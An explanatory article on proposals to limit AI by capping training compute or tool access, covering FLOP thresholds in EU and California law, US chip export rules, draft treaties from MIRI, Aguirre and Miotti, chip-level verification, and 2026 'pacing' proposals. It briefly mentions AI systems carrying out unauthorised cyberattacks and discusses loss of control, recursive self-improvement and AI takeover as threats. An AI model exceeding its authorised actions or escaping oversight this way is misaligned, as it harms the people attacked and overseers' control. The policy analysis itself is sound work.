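# Capping compute or tool access to limit AI systems

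## What a cap on compute or tools is

A cap on compute or tools is a rule that limits what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do by limiting what goes into them. Compute is the computing power a developer uses to train or run an AI system. Tools are what the system can use to act or fetch information, such as a web browser, a command line, an email account or a database. A government might forbid companies to train any system with more than a set amount of compute. A bank might let an AI assistant read customer records but give it no way to change them. Neither rule alters the system's inner workings.

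Pressure for some kind of limit on AI grew in 2026, after AI systems carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. By December, advocacy groups, technical experts and industry leaders were urging the US Congress to intervene, AP reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

### Training and running a model

Most of the debate concerns large language models, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights in two main stages. During pretraining, the model predicts each next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text, and the training software adjusts the weights slightly each time to make the right guess more likely. A lower pretraining loss, often expressed as perplexity, means the model is better at predicting text it has not seen. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the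 developer sets the model tasks and rewards the attempts that succeed. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants.

Running a trained model is called inference. Each answer uses some compute, and across a very large number of users this adds up. Heffernan, in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, puts inference at roughly two-thirds of all AI compute in 2026. A rule that covers only training runs therefore leaves most AI computing untouched.

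An agent is a model that takes actions through tools in pursuit of a goal. The model writes a request, such as to open a file. Ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, which the model reads before deciding on the next step. An agent's abilities depend as much on its tools as on its model. A model with no command line, for example, may write a good program but be unable to run it. Restricting tools can therefore immediately change what a finished system does, whereas a limit on training compute affects only future systems.

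Regulators are interested in compute because more of it has generally produced more capable models. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI reported that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as its size, training data and compute grow, a pattern known as a scaling law. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) argues that because training with more compute consistently gives AI systems more sophisticated capabilities, a government that can identify and regulate large amounts of compute can influence AI's effects on the world. AI companies have also acted on the belief that more compute produces more capable models. Heffernan, using Epoch AI's figures, reports that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

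Each further step in capability requires multiplying compute, rather than adding a fixed amount. If each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before, a developer that loses nine-tenths of its compute falls back one step. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses this to argue that American labs could give up a large share of their compute and lose less ground than most people expect. This is reassuring for a country worried about its lead, but it also means a regulator cannot expect a modest cut in compute to produce a large cut in capability.

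### Counting in FLOP

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers with fractional parts. The total computation in a training run is measured in FLOP, and the speed of a chip, or of a cluster of many chips wired together, is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The two units are related in the same way as miles and miles per hour.

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform at most about 10^15 FLOP/s, or a million billion operations per second. Ten thousand of them have a combined peak speed of 10^19 FLOP/s, enough to perform 10^25 FLOP in about eleven and a half days and 10^26 FLOP in about 116 days. Real clusters fall well short of their peak because chips spend time waiting for data from other chips, so actual runs take perhaps two or three times as long.

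Regulators can write a limit in either unit, as *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out. A developer with 1,000 H100s would be far below a speed limit of 10^19 FLOP/s, yet in a little over three years at peak speed it could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. A limit on total FLOP would cover that run. But an inspector can check a speed limit by counting chips, while checking a total requires finding out what the chips were doing and for how long.

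### Four instruments that share a number

Suppose a legislature settles on 10^26 FLOP. It can still do very different things with the figure.

A compute cap prohibits training runs above a set size. A reporting threshold allows them, but a developer that exceeds the threshold takes on duties such as testing the model, publishing a safety plan or notifying an authority. A licensing rule requires permission in advance for the larger run or for the release of the resulting model. Its effect depends on how freely officials grant permission, and ranges from a ban, if they always refuse, to a reporting duty with a wait for approval, if they always agree. An export restriction limits who abroad may receive chips, not what companies at home do with theirs. Governments usually run export restrictions through licences, which is one reason people confuse the two.

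Inconsistent terms add to the confusion. Koopmanschap and Barten use "compute threshold" to mean the amount of compute above which a violation of an international agreement becomes possible, so inspectors must monitor every combination of chips above it. Their threshold is closer to a means of enforcing a cap than to the reporting thresholds now in law.

Some proposals fall between the types. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release, for a 30-day review that could be extended by another 30 days. Release would then generally depend on carrying out the agency's recommendations. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill also lets a developer go ahead if the government misses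 its deadline. This is a licensing requirement with a time limit on the government's review, and it does not limit compute.

### Why regulators reach for compute

AI development also needs data, research ideas and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute differs from these other inputs in four ways. Inspectors can detect it, because large numbers of chips fill buildings and draw a great deal of electricity. Owners and governments can deny people access to it, because a chip in one company's data centre cannot also be in another's. Regulators can measure it, and very few firms make the chips. Data and ideas have none of these features to the same degree. People can copy a dataset in minutes, and ChinaTalk lists espionage, blog posts and San Francisco house parties among the ways methods travel from American to Chinese laboratories.

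Koopmanschap and Barten describe how few companies supply each stage of AI chip production. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the specialised packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce that high-bandwidth memory. With so few factories to watch, Koopmanschap and Barten think it is feasible to track every new AI chip from fabrication to installation and, in the worst case, to halt production altogether. They assess only technical feasibility, not whether the governments of Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States would agree, which is probably the harder question.

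Another advantage of using quantity is that a developer can estimate a run's FLOP before starting it, but can learn what the model can do only afterwards. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on large AI models, reflects this concern with timing. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), directs a state department to review the law's definitions every year. Among other things, the department must consider whether a developer can tell before training begins that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

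Each of these advantages has a limit. Chips can be counted, but the count is incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of an estimated 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide to the company that owns them. The stock is also growing quickly. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, cite a doubling time of about nine months, which would mean some 200 million chips by the end of 2028. Control over chips is also weaker once a model exists. Sastry and colleagues concede that after a developer publishes a model's weights, many people can download it and run it on their own machines, leaving no large central stock of compute to regulate.

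Compute can be governed because it is concentrated in a few organisations, but according to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the organisations that control it also set the agenda for what developers build and test. Cloud companies that could keep records and enforce limits for a government are also among the firms those limits would affect.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act uses the lower of the two compute thresholds now in law. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP in total, and so classes it as a model with systemic risk. Crossing the threshold triggers no prohibition, but the provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.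 The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and the AI Act Service Desk notes that a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive in that designation.

SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, counting compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. A developer above the threshold must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the approach as structured transparency that avoids freezing the technology.

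The 10^26 figure had already appeared in federal policy. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register in 2023, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. It also required reports on any computing cluster with a theoretical speed above 10^20 operations per second, so it set thresholds for both total operations and speed. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. His June 2026 order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary review in which developers may give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Under one clause, the framework cannot be read as authority for mandatory licensing. AP reports that an accord Trump signed in September with the heads of the largest AI companies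 is also voluntary.

The thresholds are disputed even as triggers for paperwork, with the EU's criticized as too low and the American one as too high. In April 2026 Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would soon pass the EU's threshold, which dates from 2023, and that experts and EU governments wanted it updated. In the United States, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the state of the art, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. He said better methods account for much of the recent improvement, and since June his company has recommended lowering the American threshold to 10^25 for large developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, objects that a 10^25 threshold would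 burden smaller firms and is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). A revenue test like California's would meet much of the first objection. The second implies that either some companies use more than ten times as much compute as Anthropic or outsiders' estimates are too high. It is hard to tell which, because although compute can be measured in principle, laboratories usually keep the numbers secret, and a regulator depends on developers to disclose them.

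No government appears to have a binding cap on training compute in force. The closest measure is a US export policy. In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to case-by-case review of licences for certain chips bound for China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) sets out the conditions. One of them, in the version the Federal Register released for public inspection, is that total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States. This limit rises with US sales, and it does not restrict how many chips a Chinese firm may own in total or how much training it may do with them. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced AI chips for Chinese companies, according to Reuters'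 *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*.

A further rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that will provide Chinese and certain other foreign companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 H100s, which at peak speed would need roughly five months to reach the EU's 10^25 line. The law firm Katten stresses in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the rule does not ban American chips. The rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have capped the computing power that many countries could import, and which the government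 never enforced.

Other American measures restrict things related to compute. Voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres in November 2026, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring. These may slow the growth of compute in particular places, though much of the opposition concerns energy use and the environment. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists. Both bills target what a system can do. Caps on compute itself are still at the stage of draft treaties.

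Nobody has yet seen a legal cap on training compute succeed or fail, so the evidence has to come from chip controls, the restrictions that companies place on their own agents, and older limits on farmland, fishing boats and warships. A compute cap would share a problem with those older limits. Output depends on several inputs, and people held to a fixed amount of one can use more of the others, or better versions of them. For example, a developer that may not exceed 10^26 FLOP can still look for methods that get more out of each operation. The question is whether limiting an input also limits the output, and for how long.

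## Ceilings on the size of training runs

Since 2023, several authors have drafted international agreements that would forbid any training run above a fixed number of FLOP. The drafts specify what officials would have to count, inspect and punish, but their proposed ceilings differ by a factor of a thousand.

Their main target is artificial superintelligence, AI that is substantially better than people at all intellectual tasks. They fear that a developer could lose control of such a system, which could lead to human extinction, so they want a prohibition, while California and the EU ask for reports and testing.

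### Four proposals

The earliest proposal came from Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed that states ban AI systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, for military as well as civilian purposes. Developers of systems trained with between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show that they followed safeguards such as information security and outside audits. States would declare their large concentrations of advanced chips, negotiate to create an international agency, and meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds. Miotti expected the thresholds to fall, since better methods would let developers build dangerous systems with less compute.

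In April 2025, Miotti and several co-authors published a new plan, *A Narrow Path*. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, its ban starts at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times higher than the earlier threshold of 10^24, and the plan also sets a speed limit of 10^19 FLOP/s. By then a ban at 10^24 would have covered dozens of existing models, which may explain the change.

The 2025 revision of Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) also proposes a hard limit of 10^27 FLOP on the compute behind any model. It adds a limit of 10^20 FLOP/s on running the model, the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s. The speed limit would restrict how fast a finished system can work, so it would still apply after training ends. Aguirre noted that 10^27 FLOP was more than any developer had used. He intends the caps as a backstop against superintelligence and does not expect the 10^27 limit to prevent AI that could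 badly disrupt society. To prevent such disruption, he relies on legal liability. Developers would answer for any harm, even without proof of fault, if their systems combined high capability, generality and autonomy. Models at least ten times below both caps could claim an exemption.

Aguirre is also the most specific about what to count. A model's total would include the compute used to prepare its data and for any later fine-tuning. If a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation, the small model's total would include the large model's. If the large model took 9 × 10^26 FLOP and the small one 2 × 10^26, the small model's total would be 1.1 × 10^27, which is over the limit. Failed trials would not count if a person decided to discard them, so a laboratory could use far more than 10^27 FLOP on a research programme without breaking the rule.

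*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that together could halt large training runs. Chips would carry tamper-proof limits on the FLOP they perform, a registry would track who holds them, and governments would restrict production and exports. The proposal is less committed to a figure, but mentions 10^25 FLOP as the kind of initial ceiling that regulators cite, with closer scrutiny for developers that cross it. A later comparison that Koopmanschap wrote with Barten lists the same figure as the threshold for an outright ban. Al Ramiah and colleagues want an expert panel to revise the ceiling, lowering it whenever a model matches the previous best on a broad set of tests with less compute. If developers could reach with 5 × 10^24 FLOP what had once taken 10^25, the panel might halve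 the ceiling. They would not let the tests trigger the pause directly, because testers can look only for dangers they have already thought of.

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, California. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require advance approval for runs above 10^22, and limit further training of existing models to 10^23.

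The table follows the comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten and adds Miotti's original treaty. The last column shows how long 10,000 H100s at peak speed would take to reach each ban's threshold.

| Proposal | Training banned above | Speed limit | Oversight begins at | Time to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | 10^24 FLOP | None | 10^21 FLOP | 28 hours |
| Miotti and co-authors, 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP or 10^17 FLOP/s | 3.2 years |
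| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for further training of existing models) | None | 10^22 FLOP or more than 16 H100s | 28 hours |
| Aguirre, 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s | 3.2 years |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | 10^25 FLOP | None | Not specified | 12 days |

In the 2025 Miotti plan, the limit on computing speed may matter more than the limit on total training compute, because the largest cluster allowed would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP.

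A ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP would have stopped both the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which Scher and colleagues estimate took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Neither was the most advanced model of its time, and a run at that ceiling costs only around a million dollars. A ban above 10^27 would not have affected most of Anthropic's 2026 models, which stayed below 10^26. If Sacks is right that leading models use about 10^27, such a ban would start to constrain developers only when they trained larger models.

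### Choosing the numbers

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains how the institute chose its thresholds. Its staff would rather limit what a model can do, and chose FLOP only because developers can estimate it in advance.

A ceiling is hard to set because nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to train a superintelligence. Companies use scaling laws to forecast how well a big model will predict text, extending the curve they get from several small ones. It is notoriously difficult to infer from that forecast how good the model will be at tasks such as designing a weapon or doing AI research. The curve also assumes fixed methods and data, and both keep improving.

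MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard. It therefore set the ban's threshold well below the most capable models of late 2025, which it judged not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. The gap allows for methods to improve during the one or two years MIRI expected to pass before an agreement took effect. MIRI also worried that the danger might be close, since AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models would give novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons. It acknowledges that it is gambling that nobody could train a superintelligence within the 10^24 limit using the methods available when the agreement begins.

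The fog argument is a good reason to set a low ceiling, but it would support 10^23 as well as 10^24. Two other considerations favor a higher number. MIRI wants people to have the most advanced AI that does not add substantially to the risk of catastrophe. Larger runs would also be easier for inspectors to spot, since 100,000 chips working on a 10^26 run are much more noticeable than 1,000 chips working on a 10^24 run. MIRI gave the second consideration little weight, so its inspectors would have to look for much smaller facilities than Aguirre's would.

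The monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP is high enough that hobbyists and ordinary computer users should not cross it by accident. According to Scher and colleagues, models of that size have seemed harmless so far. Monitors could also test the models that developers train with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to see whether anyone was getting more capability out of the same amount of compute.

The separate limit of 10^23 FLOP deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP, and developers had published the weights of many of them. Governments cannot take back files that people have downloaded, so the agreement lets people keep using these models and restricts only how much further anyone may train them. Miotti's 2023 treaty would ban possession and use as well as development. Without the 10^23 limit, a developer could take a model trained with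 5 × 10^24 FLOP, add 9 × 10^23 more, and end up far above the ban's threshold without starting an illegal run. With the limit, one run can add at most a fiftieth of the compute already used to train that model. The draft sets the limit for each run and does not make clear whether a developer could do several such runs in a row, but inspectors could refuse, since every run above 10^22 needs their approval.

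### How long the chips would take

The agreement covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, so 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10^16. Running continuously, 16 unregistered H100s would reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about a week. They would need about two years to reach the ban threshold, which is a hundred times higher.

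Ten thousand H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in about 17 minutes and 10^24 in about 28 hours. The institute drew its line so low because smaller hidden clusters could also break the ban, in 12 days with 1,000 chips or about four months with 100.

Scher and colleagues get the same times without assuming peak speed. They assume the chips are idle half the time but use 8-bit numbers, which roughly doubles an H100's speed and offsets the idle time. Switching to shorter numbers would not reduce a developer's official total, because the agreement counts either the operations actually performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

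Splitting a large cluster into groups of 16 would not help either, because chips count together if they share a site, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work on the same job over a network.

### The institute's regime, step by step

Two bodies would run the agreement. The Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would decide by consensus. A technical body under a Director-General would handle the daily work. In an emergency the Director-General could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

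Each country would have 120 days from the start of the agreement to find every covered cluster on its territory and register it with the technical body. The register would list locations, chip types, quantities and serial numbers. Countries would have to update it at least every 90 days. Governments could find clusters through compulsory reporting, sales records and interviews with technicians who build data centres. Scher and colleagues admit that the smallest clusters would be hard to find.

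Within the same 120 days, countries would have to bring all these chips into monitored sites. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to send their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now. Moving chips later would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials certified its destruction, so an owner could not simply claim that missing chips had been scrapped. Of the eight plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, this is the only one that gathers chips into monitored sites.

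Inspectors would also track new chips from the making of the processor and memory, through packaging and assembly, to installation at a registered site. Any factory they could not track would have to stop making AI chips. Member countries could normally buy chips from one another, but they would need the Council's consent to sell each other chip-making machines, because a country might join, build up its own factories and then leave. The technical body would normally refuse sales to countries outside the agreement. The Council could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, capping the stock of chips as well as training.

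At the monitored sites, inspectors need to tell training apart from inference. With 2025 methods, training requires much faster connections between chips than inference does. Slow cables would therefore let a data centre answer users' questions while making a large training run impractical. Inspectors could also use cameras, measure power use and repeat a declared job to see whether the results match. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

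Aguirre would rely more on the chips themselves, which would perform only a set amount of computation before needing fresh permission from a remote authority. The authority could shut a chip down by withholding permission, and could check its location by timing its reply to a signed message. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within a millisecond can be no more than about 150 kilometres away. Aguirre believes the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version. Scher and colleagues think owners could exploit security weaknesses in current chips, and expect robust controls to take another two to five years to develop.

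Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are closer to Scher's view in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the RAND research organisation. They describe six independent ways to check compliance. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence need no new technology. The other three use security features inside the chips, devices that tap the traffic between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. They expect that cheats could get around these technical methods until research makes substantial progress. An agreement signed soon would therefore depend heavily on on-site inspectors and people willing to talk.

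Before a training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer's government would send the technical body the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques from an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and halt the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

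A more lenient version of the text appears as *Article IV* on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It lets the developer go ahead if the international agency does not respond within 30 days, though the agency can extend the deadline by giving notice. Under the stricter version, the run cannot go ahead without a response, so a slow or hostile inspector could block it by not replying.

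A member that suspected a hidden project could ask for a challenge inspection, and if the Council approved, the country concerned would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. The draft allows up to 20 such inspections a year in each country. But the Council approves them by consensus, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries run their own checks, with access to everything the technical body collects. Members would also promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and other surveillance, and to offer asylum to whistleblowers.

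To stop developers from getting around the FLOP limit with better methods, the agreement also restricts research on new training techniques for general-purpose models, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. Officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, and perhaps a few hundred of them are critical to the most advanced work. They concede that a small team with ordinary computers might go unnoticed. The restrictions also raise a legal problem. American law treats some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it, but the Supreme Court has never decided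 whether this is constitutional. The government dropped a 1979 case that might have settled the question.

A country accused of cheating would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Council could then order closer monitoring, require the country to give up hardware or call for sanctions. The draft also permits "protective actions", which include sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI facilities. Any member could take these actions if it had credible evidence that someone was building superintelligence in breach of the agreement, even in a country that never signed it. Other members would promise not to retaliate. Similar treaties often leave such threats unstated, but Scher and colleagues argue that clear consequences deter better. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first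 have to hand over or disable its covered chips, and it would still face protective actions.

### Objections to setting a number

Even a perfectly enforced ceiling might not limit the danger. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors could prove a developer stayed below some number of operations, but showing that the number addresses the risk would take a separate analysis. MIRI acknowledges that good data and methods can produce a better model with fewer FLOP, and that researchers know less about the effect of compute used after pretraining or while running a model. It replies that officials can move the thresholds as they learn more, and that limits on research would keep the relation between FLOP and capability more stable. That reply depends on the research limits, which are probably the hardest part of the agreement to verify.

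Scher and colleagues argue against waiting until the danger is clearer, because a late ban would have to cover much more. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control who runs it as well as who trains the next one, and checking how people use a finished model is more intrusive than checking training. They also reject a pause by one country, estimating that the United States would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. In the version published in July 2026, they still wrote that governments lacked the political will for an agreement. They suggest starting with cheaper steps, such as locating chips and opening hotlines between governments.

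A low ceiling would also deprive people of the benefits of better AI. Scher and colleagues accept that this loss is real, and would reduce it by keeping existing models in service and allowing exemptions for fields such as medical technology and self-driving cars, including some runs above 10^24 FLOP. Aguirre argues that the loss would be smaller than it seems, because specialised systems need far less compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth of the FLOP of OpenAI's GPT-4. He also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought models of GPT-4's generation could support 20 or 30 years of economic growth without bigger ones. Aguirre grants that cures for some diseases would come later, but argues that a society that waits can still build more powerful systems once it knows how to control them, whereas a disaster may be permanent. His argument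 is persuasive if the risk is as large as he believes, but someone who thinks the risk is very small would give more weight to the patients who have to wait.

Other proposals would let an international laboratory train larger models than anyone else may. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes one by Bilge in which only a joint laboratory could train models above 10^23 FLOP and nobody could go above 2.5 × 10^25. Miotti and Wasil proposed a similar consortium for models above 10^24 FLOP. Such a laboratory could study how to make powerful AI safe without companies racing one another. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably follow human values, and that putting an international body in charge does not change that. The disagreement is partly about timing, since they include a globally monitored development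 project among the possible conditions for lifting the ban.

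## Limits on how AI companies use compute and how fast they advance

In 2026 much of the American debate turned from fixed ceilings to the more modest aim of letting companies keep building stronger models, but more slowly. Supporters call this "pacing the frontier", where the frontier means the most capable current models. That summer more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for this pacing, according to *How to pace the US frontier*, which presents proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

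Their main worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then help build the next ones. This has partly begun. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and found that its models' progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed. METR estimated the new pace at 1.3 to 3 times the earlier one and thought that Anthropic's own use of AI probably accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a software developer's blog.

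Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed calls for a slowdown because he saw no good use for the extra time. The models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that this had changed, and that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on safety. A year or two is therefore a reasonable yardstick for the proposals, which differ widely in how much time they would gain.

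### Capping the share of compute spent on research

A limit on the size of a single training run does not cover the many smaller experiments a company runs to learn how to train its next model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research, which would limit both the experiments and the large training runs.

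In one example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 19% for serving customers, 4% for software that watches for misuse and 4% for other research, and leaves 7% idle. About 2 points of the customers' share also count as capabilities work, because the company trains new models on those conversations, which brings the total to 66%. To meet a cap of 15%, the company would have to cut its capabilities work by more than three-quarters. It could keep earning money from the freed compute by selling it to customers, or use it for safety research. A training ban by itself does not offer this compensation.

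Larsen and Dean define capabilities work broadly, as anything that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. This includes experimenting with training methods, preparing data, training stronger models, and running existing models to help with any of these. They admit they cannot define its boundary precisely, but they think the exact boundary matters little as long as a company cannot make large capability gains through work classified as something else.

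The company would first log who ran each job, what type of chip it ran on and for how many hours. For most jobs, the log would also record the model and data involved. Because chips differ in speed, the company would convert the hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents. An hour on a chip twice as fast as an H100 would count as two. Software and staff would then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else.

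Next the company would publish the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an error estimate and a list of discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects that it had classed as something other than capabilities work. These would be picked at random in proportion to the compute they used, so a large misclassified project would be more likely to be picked than a small one. An outside auditor would check the whole disclosure. Larsen and Dean suggest that companies start by including it in the safety plans that California's SB 53 requires, then move it as soon as possible to something like their financial reports, where false statements carry real liability.

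They think other kinds of limit need these records too. For instance, a company that had promised to use safer but slower methods could do so on some of its chips and misreport what the rest were doing. An audit covering every chip would make that harder, and would let rivals believe a company that said it was slowing down.

The audit is the proposal's weak point. In the full version, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Dean and Larsen concede that the basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a cap would put companies under heavy pressure to get around it. With additional measures, they think auditors could hold the error to about 6% even under that pressure. If they mean 6% of all the company's compute, a company reporting 15% might really be using 21%, which is still less than a third of the 66% it started with. An audit with that much error would be good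 enough to show a large cut but of little use for policing a small one. The 6% figure is an estimate for an audit that has not yet been tried, and Dean and Larsen, who say they published quickly because the matter was urgent, are not very confident in any particular detail.

They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would cause a one-year delay in the "intelligence explosion", the burst of very fast progress they expect once AI can do AI research by itself. A simple calculation gives a similar answer. Going from 66% to 15% would divide a company's research compute by 4.4. According to figures Heffernan cites, training compute for leading models has been growing about fivefold a year, and at that rate a company would make up the loss in about eleven months. This assumes all research compute grows as fast as compute for the largest training runs, so the agreement may be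 partly luck.

The cap applies to a share of compute, so a company that doubled its stock of chips could double its capabilities research and still comply. Larsen and Dean say that a year is most likely too short to prevent a takeover by AI, and they want governments to use that time to put something more durable in place. One of the two plans they name is MIRI's international agreement.

An earlier version, from August, instead set minimum shares for other uses. Companies would have to spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and at least 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities. To avoid arguments over what counts as safety research, the AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the code and results of everything done with that 25%, with some exceptions. A company that counted capabilities research as safety research would then fund the work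 alone while its competitors also benefited. The group still assumes that safety research would improve capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. It suggests starting with a safety minimum of only 5%, so that little would be lost if companies misused all of it.

The group acknowledges that a constant share gains most of its extra time early on, while models are relatively weak. That time would be more useful later, when the danger is greater and models are good enough to help with safety research. The group would prefer to limit the risk directly, with outside assessors working inside each company to estimate its chance of causing a catastrophe. But assessors can be wrong or give way to pressure, and a hostile government could use their judgements to punish a company it disliked. A compute share leaves less room for this because it is the same for every company.

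### Waiting before a new model can do research

Another way to slow self-improvement is to have companies wait a set time before using their newest model to build the next one. Anthropic made the first such promise on 30 November. It will not use any model that advances the frontier for research aimed at making future models more capable until 14 days after training it. Research on safety and security is exempt. The company described this as an experiment, and the waiting period could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

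Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its safety work and its protection against theft. This delay affects only that model, while the 14-day rule will apply to each model.

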